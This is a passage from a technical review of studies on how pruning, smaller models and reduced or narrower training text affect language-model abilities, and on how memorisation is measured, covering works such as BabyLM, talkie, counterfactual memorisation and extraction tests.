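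Storing examples may still help a model learn the rule. Huang's team suggest that a larger network retains traces of rare examples long enough to combine them into something general. If so, memorising is part of how the model learns the rule, and evidence that large models memorise more is not evidence that they haven't learned rules.

The storage explanation is right when there is no rule to learn. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer with about 1,900 parameters learned only 8.2% of a list of capital cities, while one with about 6,200 parameters learned them all. A capital can't be worked out from its country's name, so the smaller model failed to memorise the list. A steep fall in performance as models get smaller can therefore come from losing either stored facts or rules.

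The OLMo experiments varied how common the tasks were but did not systematically vary their complexity. They also did not include small models trained for far longer than usual, which many developers now produce. The evidence that a small language model would never catch up is therefore weaker than for the regression tasks, where the researchers could prove it.

### Recall and reading

Jin and colleagues tested how pruning affects different abilities by varying where a model could find the answer. Some questions came with no text, so the model had to recall a fact from its training. Others came with a passage that contained the answer. In a third set, the passage contained a made-up answer that contradicted the facts, and the model had to repeat it. The researchers also showed models 32 examples of an arbitrary rule for classifying lists of four numbers and asked them to classify a new list.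 The table gives the share of weights the researchers could remove before the average accuracy of four models fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | Source of the answer | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no passage | Training | 30% |
| WebQuestions, no passage | Training | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with a passage | Passage, or training | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, with a passage | Passage, or training | 60% |
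| Questions with a made-up answer | Passage | 70% |
| Classification by a linear rule or a small neural network | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Classification by a decision tree | Examples in the prompt | 70% |

The 5% limit makes some of the classification results look better than they are. On a task with two classes, guessing is right half the time. A model that scored 70% could fall to 66.5% without crossing the limit, while losing more than a sixth of its advantage over guessing. The questions with passages don't have this problem, since a guess would almost never be right, and they show the same contrast with recall. Pruning even improved some scores. OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, did 9.7% better on the made-up answers, perhaps because pruning had weakened the memories it had to override.

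Separately trained OPT models show a similar contrast. They were all trained on the same number of tokens, so size isn't confounded with the amount of training data, as it is in the LLaMA family. Recall fell by more than 5% from the 30-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one. On questions that came with passages, the 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5% of the largest model.

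Jin's team suggest that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while learning from a prompt may depend on a small set of parameters that many tasks share. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) argues that better training methods can reduce the number of parameters a model needs for grammar and procedures, but that stored facts contain a certain amount of information and always take up room. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size improved factual recall by about the same amount, so on this measure knowledge declines gradually as models get smaller.

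Jin's results are good evidence that large models contain more than stored answers, because a model with only stored answers should not keep its ability to use new information in a prompt after pruning. But copying an answer from a passage is a simple skill, and most of the tasks don't require several steps of reasoning.

### Does reasoning survive longer than knowledge?

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes knowledge from reasoning by how much a model must transform information to reach an answer. Recalling a date requires little transformation, much less than a calculation does. Most tasks need both knowledge and reasoning, which is one reason researchers disagree about which ability depends more on model size.

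Studies of separately trained models mostly find that knowledge depends more on model size than reasoning does. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. A larger model trained on less text did best on factual questions, while a smaller model trained on more text did best on programming, which the researchers used as a stand-in for reasoning.

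This might have happened only because the training text contained about three times as much factual material as code. Roberts and colleagues checked by varying the share of code from 11% to more than 80%, and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. For each skill, adding relevant text increased the best model size. When the shares were equal, factual questions still favoured larger models than code did. The researchers ran this check only at their smallest compute budget, and code may not be typical of reasoning, so the result is only suggestive.

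Two smaller pieces of evidence support this. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning improved with size mainly between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, while knowledge kept improving beyond that. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) reused models' layers to give them more steps of computation without adding parameters, which improved reasoning considerably but left the capacity for knowledge almost unchanged. But larger models can also reason worse. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025), the best size for inferring missing links in a network of facts depended on the network's complexity, and models above that size did worse.

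Experiments on compressed models often show the opposite pattern. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that pruning half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with the Wanda method preserved 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% of its score on reasoning tests. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would still score well above zero by guessing, whereas GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires a numerical answer. The table corrects for this by showing how much of a model's advantage over guessing remains on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

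| Model and method | MMLU score | Advantage kept | GSM8K score | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 61.4 → 40.6 | 43% | 76.8 → 19.5 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, half the weights pruned (SparseGPT) | 61.4 → 48.3 | 64% | 76.8 → 36.9 | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, half the layers removed, then retrained | 61.4 → 60.9 | 99% | 76.8 → 30.0 | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, narrower layers, then retrained | 61.4 → 58.0 | 91% | 76.8 → 51.6 | 67% |
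| Qwen-2.5-7B, half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 71.8 → 67.0 | 90% | 86.7 → 75.8 | 87% |

After the correction, pruning still harms reasoning more than knowledge in Llama, but the difference almost disappears in Qwen. The difference is largest in the model that lost half its layers, which kept nearly all its advantage on MMLU while its GSM8K score fell by more than half. This fits the evidence from *Beyond Parameters* that reasoning depends on the number of computing steps as well as the number of parameters, because a network with fewer layers can perform fewer operations in sequence. The retrained models were helped by further training on the original model's outputs, which the pruned ones did not get.

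Small errors also add up over long solutions. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) pruned half the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Its score fell from 99.9% to 97.6% on a test about the order of events, from 79.8% to 71.6% on a logic test, and from 65.6% to 23.3% on AIME, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems. If each solution has 100 steps, reducing the probability of getting a step right from 99.6% to 98.5% is enough to cut the score from 67% to 22%.

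Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the number of parameters matters more for knowledge than for reasoning. Their pruning results alone only weakly support this, because pruning halved the score on MuSiQue, which requires the model to recall and combine several facts, but reduced the score on AIME even more. Their comparison between model sizes is better evidence. A model with 8 billion parameters, also trained on R1's outputs, scored 42.2% on AIME, about two-thirds of the larger model's score, but matched none of the MuSiQue answers exactly.

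Pruning can also damage reasoning in ways that have little to do with how many weights are removed. von Rad and colleagues found that using reasoning examples to choose which weights to remove improved the pruned models' reasoning by up to 50%. According to *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), Lucas and colleagues found that pruned models write longer and less accurate chains of reasoning. So a model whose reasoning score collapses after pruning may have kept much of the method but lost the precision needed to carry it out.

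### Finding a solution and holding one

The 8-billion-parameter model that solves 42% of AIME problems was trained by distillation, on a larger model's outputs. As with pruning, its success shows that a network of that size can hold methods for solving such problems, but does not show that it could have found them by itself. If a small model trained from scratch fails where a distilled or pruned model of the same size succeeds, it failed because it did not learn the solution, not because it lacked the capacity to store it.

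In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to recognise handwritten even digits, either from scratch or by distillation from a network with two layers of 1,200 units. They also pruned the large network and briefly retrained what remained. Networks trained from scratch or by distillation did not consistently reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden units, but pruned networks could reach it with fewer. The smaller networks could evidently hold a solution that ordinary training did not reliably find.

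The researchers found that pruning had a similar advantage for language models that predict Python code. Pruning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and retraining it required less data than training a model of the same reduced size from scratch or by distillation. But this comparison leaves out the enormous amount of text the pruned model had already seen. After some retraining, removing parts of the model at random also worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least useful for Python, so the advantage can't depend on keeping only a self-contained circuit for Python.

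A larger network may find solutions more easily because it starts with more randomly set parameters. According to Huang and colleagues, Edelman and colleagues found that a wider network is more likely to start with some units that already respond slightly to the features a task requires. Training can then strengthen those units, and pruning can later remove many of the unnecessary ones.

Even when a network's size is fixed, whether it learns a task can depend on what other tasks it learns. Michaud and colleagues tested this with parity problems on strings of 64 bits. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to compute the parity of a different group of four bits. In a fifth task, it had to compute the parity of all 16 of these bits. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the fifth, usually within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the fifth task alone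 learned it within 2 billion examples.

The networks that failed had the same number of units as those that succeeded and saw at least as many examples of the task, so a shortage of units or examples can't explain the difference. The simple tasks probably helped because a network that has learned the four small parities only has to combine their results, instead of discovering all 16 relevant bits at once. Networks with two hidden layers, which can compute the small parities in one layer and combine them in the next, learned much faster than those with one.

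The researchers call this task contrived and point out that many narrow systems train well on narrow data. The task still shows that a network can lose a skill when its developers remove examples of other skills from the training data. If they kept every example of the fifth task but removed the four simple tasks, the score on the fifth would collapse, even though the networks trained on all five had not memorised its answers.

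## Language models trained on less or narrower text

Researchers can reduce the amount of text a language model trains on, the range of that text, or both. A random tenth of a collection of web pages still covers most subjects, with fewer examples of each, while removing everything written after 1930 eliminates some subjects. Reducing the amount degrades some abilities much sooner than others. Narrowing the range can remove an ability completely, even when the model still trains on hundreds of billions of tokens.

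### Grammar comes before facts

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2021) compared versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words. RoBERTa is a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides instead of predicting the next word. For each of the four smaller amounts of text, the models' developers tried 10 to 25 combinations of network size and training settings and released the best three, so settings designed for large datasets did not hold the small-data models back.

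The main grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Scores improved most between 1 million and 100 million words of training text. With 100 million words, the models were within 9 points of human accuracy, and increasing the text to 30 billion words added only 6 points. The models learned subject-verb agreement almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words. Constructions that link distant parts of a sentence, as many questions do, took up to 100 million. Even the model trained on 30 billion words never properly learned some contrasts, such as the one between "nobody ate more than two cookies", which is fine, and "nobody ate at least two cookies", which sounds odd.

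The models learned facts much later. Their scores on fill-in-the-blank questions about things like people's birthplaces rose fastest after 100 million words, and on many of these tests they had not levelled off at 30 billion. Scores on a commonsense test, in which the model had to work out what a pronoun referred to, improved noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words, but the test was small and its results were noisy. Scores on most of the broader tests of language understanding also rose fastest after the first billion words.

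A model trained on 100 million words would therefore have nearly all the grammar of the 30-billion-word model but lack much of its factual knowledge. The lookup table describes the facts well, because a model can't learn a person's birthplace from text that never mentions it. It describes the grammar poorly, since very few of the test sentences are likely to occur word for word in 10 million words of text. Commonsense is harder to classify, because it could arrive late whether it consists of many separate facts or of rules that take many examples to learn. Some grammatical patterns also arrive late, or not at all. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (Pérez-Mayos, 2021) likewise reports that models trained on more text know more syntax overall but don't do better on every construction.

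### The BabyLM challenge

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies finding that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how well language models perform when trained on a similar amount of text. Entrants may use up to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The standard 100-million-word collection includes conversations with children (29 million), children's stories (26 million), film subtitles (20 million) and simplified encyclopedia articles (15 million). Entrants can also put together their own collection.

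The first two rounds of the BabyLM Challenge did not limit the number of passes over the text. Extra passes improved scores in 2024, which gave teams with more computing power an advantage (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Since 2025, a model may process at most ten times its word budget, counting repeats, which is 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the larger one.

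Bazin's team collected BLiMP scores for some of the best-known models of this size.

| Model | What it learns to predict | Words of text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa (one of the small RoBERTa models) | Hidden words | 10 million | 73% |
| ELC-BERT (a 2023 winner) | Hidden words | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT (the 2024 winner) | Hidden words and next words | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-2 design, trained from scratch | Next words | 100 million | 75% |
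| GPT-BERT (the 2024 winner) | Hidden words and next words | 100 million | 86% |

ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than the GPT-2 design did with 100 million, so the choice of network and training method made more difference here than a tenfold increase in text. The comparison somewhat favors the two winners, because they came from rounds with no limit on repeating the training text. GPT-BERT's entry also took a third of its text from Cosmopedia, which a much larger language model wrote, so that text may have passed on some of what the larger model had learned. ELC-BERT used only the standard text.

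*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that the behaviour of a model trained on so little data depends mainly on its inductive bias, which is the tendency of its architecture, training method and starting parameters to favour some solutions over others. If a model trained on 10 million words fails a test, the failure is therefore at least as much evidence about that bias as about the text, and it is even weaker evidence about a different network trained on a thousand times more text.

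The most successful entries have mostly changed the network or what it learns to predict. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner of the smaller track adjusted which words it hid during training, hiding easy ones less often. The larger track's winner was a diffusion model for text. Hiding different words on each pass gives the model a new prediction task from the same sentence, which is probably one reason these methods get more out of repeated text. Many teams instead arranged the text from simple to complex, roughly as a child might encounter it, but this did not consistently help.

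*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese for the 2026 round. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the public leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words, compared with 86% for GPT-BERT in 2024. The limit on repeating training text probably accounts for some of the difference. The 2026 score is also from early in the round, so it may not be the final best.

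### What the small models miss

A score of 86% on BLiMP is close to the nearly 90% that an individual person scores, though a majority vote among people scores 96%. The small models do much worse on constructions that are rare in speech to children. A GPT-2 design trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a test of such constructions where guessing scores 50%. On the part about forming questions, these models barely beat guessing, and training on 50 million words instead of 10 million did not help.

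Yedetore and colleagues found a similar failure in 2023 in transformers trained on about 10 million words of conversations with children. The networks did not follow the correct rule on essentially the same question-forming test that Zhao's team used. When training examples fitted both a superficial rule and a grammatical one, most entries in the first BabyLM round also tended to use the superficial rule. For example, when they could sort sentences either by whether "the" comes before "a" or by the form of the main verb, they tended to use word order.

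Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models don't establish whether a learner can acquire syntax from a child's share of words without an inborn bias towards particular grammars. Wilcox (2025) and the other organisers are more positive in their article on the first round. They say that models trained on human amounts of text did learn robust generalisations about language, though not in a psychologically plausible way. The two assessments differ mostly in which constructions they emphasise. A network that has learned good heuristics for common patterns would do well on most of BLiMP and fail on rare questions, which is roughly what the small models do. A lookup table would fail on nearly all new sentences, whether their constructions were common or rare.

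Training on little text also impairs in-context learning, which is clearly a general ability. Charpentier's team wanted to save computation by giving the models some test tasks as prompts instead of training the models further on each task. They gave up because models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from a prompt. They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that induction heads appear only after a model has processed 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. An induction head is a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. It works on made-up names as well as familiar words, so it doesn't depend on having stored the answer.

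If a developer cuts training below that threshold, every ability that relies on induction heads will probably collapse, even though the larger model used a general procedure. However, Olsson's figure is for tokens processed, including repeats. BabyLM now caps processing at a billion words, so its models may lack induction heads because their training is too short, regardless of how much distinct text they see. The threshold may also depend on the kind of data. Lee and colleagues trained a network on only about 160 million tokens of cellular automata, and its attention weights were useful when transferred to ordinary language.

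### Whether BabyLM answers the sceptics

Demski treats the BabyLM results as evidence against a basic defect in deep learning, while Benson-Tilsen is unimpressed because GPT-2-level models are much weaker than current ones. Demski also expects that big companies could adopt similar methods if they run short of text, which might remove some of current models' failures to generalise.

The test results support Demski and Benson-Tilsen on different points. ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT learned most of the common grammar from 10 million words, which is hard to explain if transformers can only memorise case by case. But the abilities the two were arguing about, such as applying mathematics to a new problem, are far beyond what BabyLM tests. Zhang's team found that even ordinary factual and commonsense knowledge needs much more text than the challenge allows, so a model could match GPT-2 on grammar and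 still lack much of its knowledge.

Demski's prediction depends on whether better methods would still reduce the data needed in larger training runs. BabyLM results can't settle that, because the training text is limited to a small, fixed amount.

### Getting more out of the same text

Kim and colleagues' experiments with 200 million tokens are a better test. Stronger weight decay and averaging over many large networks lowered the best held-out loss from 3.75 with the standard recipe to an estimated limit of 3.17. At that limit, the typical probability of the correct token is 1 in 24, up from 1 in 43, with no new training text.

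Ensembling, or averaging the outputs of several networks, brought the loss of three 300-million-parameter networks below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single network of any size. Work by Allen-Zhu and Li may explain why. They showed that when several features of the data would each give the right answer, a single network tends to learn only one of them. Networks with different random starting points learn different features, and the average can use them all. If this is also true of language, a single network trained on a small text fails to learn much of the usable information in it.

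The researchers also used a trained network to generate more text, then trained a new network of the same size from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new network's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best network of that size trained on the original text alone. Because the first network could not have added facts absent from its own training data, the improvement must have come from how the second network learned. A single 300-million-parameter network trained partly on text from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so most of an ensemble's benefit does not require a huge final model.

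The clearest result for capability collapse comes from a separate experiment on mathematics. Kim's team took Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An earlier group had used 73 billion tokens of the same text. The table shows the average score on three mathematics tests.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
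| None | 24.3 |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8 |
| 4 billion tokens, average of eight such models | 40.6 |

With the original settings, cutting the text to about an eighteenth lost 8.6 of the 15 points that the full text had added. Using smaller batches and repeating the text recovered 5.2 of the lost points in a single model, and averaging eight models recovered the rest. Most of the loss was therefore due to the training recipe rather than to particular problems missing from the smaller text. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller text, because Kim's team tuned their settings for it but not for the 73 billion tokens, which might have scored higher with better settings. The eight models also take eight times as much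 computation to run as one. Still, the 4 billion tokens evidently contained enough to reach the score originally achieved with 73 billion.

Kim's team repeated the main experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the best recipe still matched the standard recipe trained on about five times as much text. In their fitted formulas for all the recipes, the part of the loss that more data could remove shrinks in proportion to about 1/D^0.235, where D is the number of tokens. A tenfold cut in text therefore multiplies that part of the loss by about 1.7, while switching from the standard recipe to the best one divides it by about 1.5. The better methods make up for most of a tenfold cut, but only a small part of a thousandfold one. This supports Demski's view that developers can make training more efficient, though these methods would not produce a model like GPT-4 from the amount of text a child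 encounters. Because the formulas describe average loss, they could miss the disappearance of a rare skill.

### A language model from 1930

The kind of text a small model trains on makes surprisingly little difference to how well it learns common grammar. In one of the studies that Bazin's team reviewed, models with the GPT-2 architecture trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same score on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Both kinds of text are full of ordinary sentences, so models can learn subject–verb agreement from either. The choice of text matters much more when it leaves out what the test covers.

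In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. That is more than a thousand times what a child hears, but it contains nothing about digital computers. They also trained a second model with the same architecture and amount of compute on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages, so any difference between the two models should come from the text.

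The researchers tested whether models like talkie could learn to program from examples. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python, which dates from 1991. For each problem, they put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt, followed by the problem, and gave the model 100 attempts. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. They tested pairs of models, one trained on old text and the other on modern text, at several levels of training compute.

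The models trained on old text improved slowly with scale but solved far fewer problems than their counterparts trained on modern text. All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

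This may show an understanding of inverse functions, as Levine's team suggest, but the evidence is weak. A model that mostly copies a nearby example and occasionally changes a symbol could also produce this program. With 100 attempts, a solution that comes up 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. A more convincing test would compare how often the model made this change with how often it made equally small changes that were wrong.

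A model trained only on text from before 1931 could not have memorised a Python program, so even its simplest correct solution must combine something it learned from other text with the examples in the prompt. This clearly demonstrates generalisation, though of a very limited kind. A mathematician from 1930 who studied the same examples would probably have got much further, as sceptics about language models would expect.

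The gap between the twins is much weaker evidence about what the web-trained model contains. FineWeb includes program code, so that model could have learned general methods of programming, memorised common functions or seen some of the test problems. In each case, removing the code from its training text would make its score collapse. Similarly, a person who had never seen a program would fail the test, but that would not show that programmers have memorised their answers.

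### Scanning errors and leaks

The twins' texts differ in quality as well as date. Every document from before 1931 had to be scanned, and the software that turned the images into text made many mistakes. When Levine and colleagues trained models on scanned and hand-typed copies of the same works, the models trained on scans achieved only 30% of the performance of those trained on hand-typed copies for the same amount of compute. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Part of talkie's disadvantage therefore comes from spelling mistakes and garbled pages, and better scanning would reduce that part even if the range of subjects stayed the same.

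Errors in the data can also improve talkie's results. Some later text got past the filters, perhaps because a library had recorded the wrong date or a modern editor had added an introduction. Talkie has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, some events of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. This matters a great deal for tests of whether it can predict history. It matters less for the Python test, since an editor's preface to an old novel is unlikely to include code, but the researchers can't completely rule out a leak. The chat version of talkie was also influenced by modern Claude models, which judged its answers during post-training and took part in practice conversations.

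Other tests show that the collapse is narrow. Talkie performs about as well as its twin on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. It does worse on general knowledge, but about half of its overall disadvantage disappears when the researchers remove questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. An average over all the tests, reported alone, would have made talkie look generally weaker, even though much of its deficit came from questions about things it had never read about.

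Talkie is also small by current standards. Its training took about 2 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of the compute for the smaller Olmo 3 model. Wei's team saw GPT-3 begin to do short sums at about this amount of compute, so a larger model might get more out of the examples in the prompt. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the developers planned a GPT-3-level successor for the summer of 2026 and expected to collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. If a larger vintage model wrote programs that weren't close copies of its examples, that would be strong evidence that ordinary text can teach general skills that carry over to programming.

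### The comparison with people

People need far less text than language models do, which is the strongest reason to think that current training methods are missing something. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Developers train the leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, about 50,000 to a million times as much. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the factor is about 30,000.

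This ratio overstates how much data a model needs for any one ability, because the models also learn dozens of languages, most of medicine and the contents of millions of web pages, which no person learns from reading 200 million words. On the common grammar tested by BLiMP, which allows a closer comparison, the best small models score within a few points of an individual person after training on about the same number of words. The gap is wider for rare constructions, and Patel's argument about how much data it takes to add a skill to a trained model suggests that it is also wide for professional skills.

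One objection to the comparison is that evolution has already done much of the brain's training. Patel answers that the human genome is far too small to store a trained network. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is smaller still, at about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters needs only two bits. Patel thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings for learning and good goals for the brain to learn from.

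I think Patel is right that the genome can't contain the equivalent of a pre-trained language model. But a learner can need much less data without inheriting much information. Kim's team made training 2.29 times as data-efficient by using larger networks and adjusting weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes, and those settings would fit in a few bytes. Evolution had far longer to find such settings, and nobody knows how much data the best ones could save. If most of the human advantage comes from such settings, it reflects how people learn and isn't evidence about what a trained network contains.

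Another objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including this input would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would remove most of the gap with a model like Olmo 3. He doubts that sensory input explains much, because people who are blind or deaf from an early age miss a large part of it and can still have normal general intelligence. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the differences between brains and artificial networks, adds that most sensory input is repetitive. Someone who looks at a computer screen for an hour receives an enormous number of bits but learns little from most of them.

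These replies argue persuasively that people don't need all their sensory input, but they are weaker against the idea that a modest amount of the right input helps a lot. A blind child still handles objects and moves around a room, and a deaf child still sees what other people are doing. When a parent says "cup" while holding one, the child gets information that is missing from a transcript. The BabyLM organisers have tested a simple version of this idea by letting models learn from images with captions. No entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own image-and-text models, and in 2025 models in that track generally scored lower than text-only ones. These results may only show that current methods are bad at using images, or that the track was poorly designed.

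Children can also choose what to pay attention to, which could in theory save a lot of data. The essay questions this because children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times, and they explore games and computers almost at random. It argues that networks learn roughly as efficiently as people in narrow, like-for-like comparisons, citing BabyLM as one example. The results on rare constructions make that example less convincing.

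The essay's own explanation is that the brain is very large for the amount it learns from and learns in a way that favours general solutions over remembering details. It proposes training networks with trillions of parameters on small, varied, selected texts, with very high learning rates to stop them settling on memorised answers. This is speculative, but Kim's results point in a similar direction, since larger networks made better use of a small text once weight decay was strong enough. By the essay's account, such a network would perform badly until late in training, as in grokking, so an experimenter who stopped at the normal time would see only a collapse.

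## Measuring memorisation

Test scores after a cut in training text are only indirect evidence of memorisation. Researchers can test for memorisation more directly by prompting a model with its own training text, or by retraining the model without a given passage. These tests often give different results, because a model can reproduce a passage it was not trained on, and a model retrained without one document can still learn a fact in it from other documents.

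### Continuing a passage word for word

The most common test is extraction. Testers give a model the beginning of a passage from its training text and count the passage as memorised if the model continues it word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained four models with the GPT-2 architecture on 33.6 billion tokens of web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25. The smallest model completed about 77,000 passages and the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, about 176,000.

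They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training text and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers searched the original text for a random sample of these and found near-duplicates of every one, such as copies with small changes in wording or punctuation. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models completed only about 1%. Most of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the test on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, which completed many software licences and other standard wording.

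Extraction therefore overstates how much a model depends on particular passages. But the 40% is not evidence of a sophisticated ability, since Liu et al. found no completion that relied on more than near-copies or simple patterns.

They also showed that a model can learn a passage that never appears intact in its training text. They made up to 2,000 different copies of a recent social media post, each with about half its tokens replaced at random. After further training on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could recite the original. This is a problem for held-out tests, because developers usually check for contamination by searching the training text for runs of words that also occur in the test questions. The developers of Llama 3, for example, looked for runs of eight shared tokens. A question can pass such a search even though the model has learned its answer from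 altered copies.

### Training with and without an example

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure how far a model's success on an example depends on having trained on it. They use a formula that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020 for image classifiers:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S].

Here S is a random subset of the available data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is the model's score on example x. E means the average over many random choices of S and many training runs. The formula subtracts the average score of models trained without x from the average score of models trained with it. The table gives invented scores for three documents, where the score is the share of tokens a model predicts correctly.

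| Document | Score with it in training | Score without it | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of car prices | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| A standard stock-market notice | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Garbled text | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A model would probably pass an extraction test on much of the stock-market notice, but the notice has a low score because the model could do almost as well without training on that particular notice. The garbled text also has a low score, because the model fails to learn it even when it is in the training data.

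Zhang's team estimated real scores by training 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents, so every document was in the training data of about 100 models. A news report written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65 and a soup recipe 0.58. An ordinary report about a suspended student scored 0.28, and two nearly identical notices about share options scored 0.04.

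Averaged over all documents, counterfactual memorisation is roughly the gap between a model's accuracy on its training text and on new text. For the news articles, these accuracies were 47.6% and 31.1%, a gap of 16.5 points. About two-thirds of the models' accuracy on a typical training article therefore didn't depend on training on it. The gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary single-pass run, because these models made 60 passes over their text and began to overfit after about five.

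Counterfactual memorisation misses facts that many documents repeat. Removing one page that names Paris as the capital of France makes almost no difference to a model trained on thousands of others, so each of those pages gets a score near zero. The model has still stored the fact, since it could not infer the answer from anything else. Consistent with this, the articles with more near-duplicates in the training data tended to have lower scores.

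### Removing one example or nine-tenths of them

In the argument from collapse, a failure after a large cut in data counts as if it were a failure after the removal of one example. Suppose two networks train on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 113. One learns a pure lookup table and the other learns the rotation algorithm. If we remove the pair 100 + 50 and retrain both, the first network has to guess the answer, while the second still gets 37. If we then retrain both on so few of the remaining pairs that even the second network only memorises, it has to guess too.

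| What the network learned from 40% of the pairs | Score on 100 + 50 after removing only that pair | Counterfactual memorisation of the pair | Held-out score after the large cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.9% | 0.99 | 0.9% |
| Rotation algorithm | 100% | 0 | 0.9% |

Removing one pair completely separates the two networks, but the two score the same after the large cut. A held-out question was never in the training data, so a network that fails on it after the cut must have lost something it learned from other examples.

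The second network would now have a high counterfactual memorisation score for any pair still in its training data. That score describes what training produces from the smaller dataset, not what it produced from the larger one.

Experimenters can also remove groups of examples. If they remove every document that gives the date of a battle, and the new model can't give the date, the old model had almost certainly stored it. A failure to add after they remove every document containing a worked sum is as ambiguous as talkie's failure to program, because the removed documents contained both the answers and the evidence for the method. A failure shows less about storage when the removed examples are more varied, and a random 90% of the training text is about as varied as they can be.

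A low score for a single example doesn't prove that a network has an algorithm, either, because heuristics learned from thousands of sums would also survive the loss of one.

### Allowing for predictable text

Training hundreds of models is far too expensive for large networks. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a measure that needs only the finished model and a sample of its training text. They split a training passage into a beginning p and a continuation s, and count it as memorised if it passes two tests:

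P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n.

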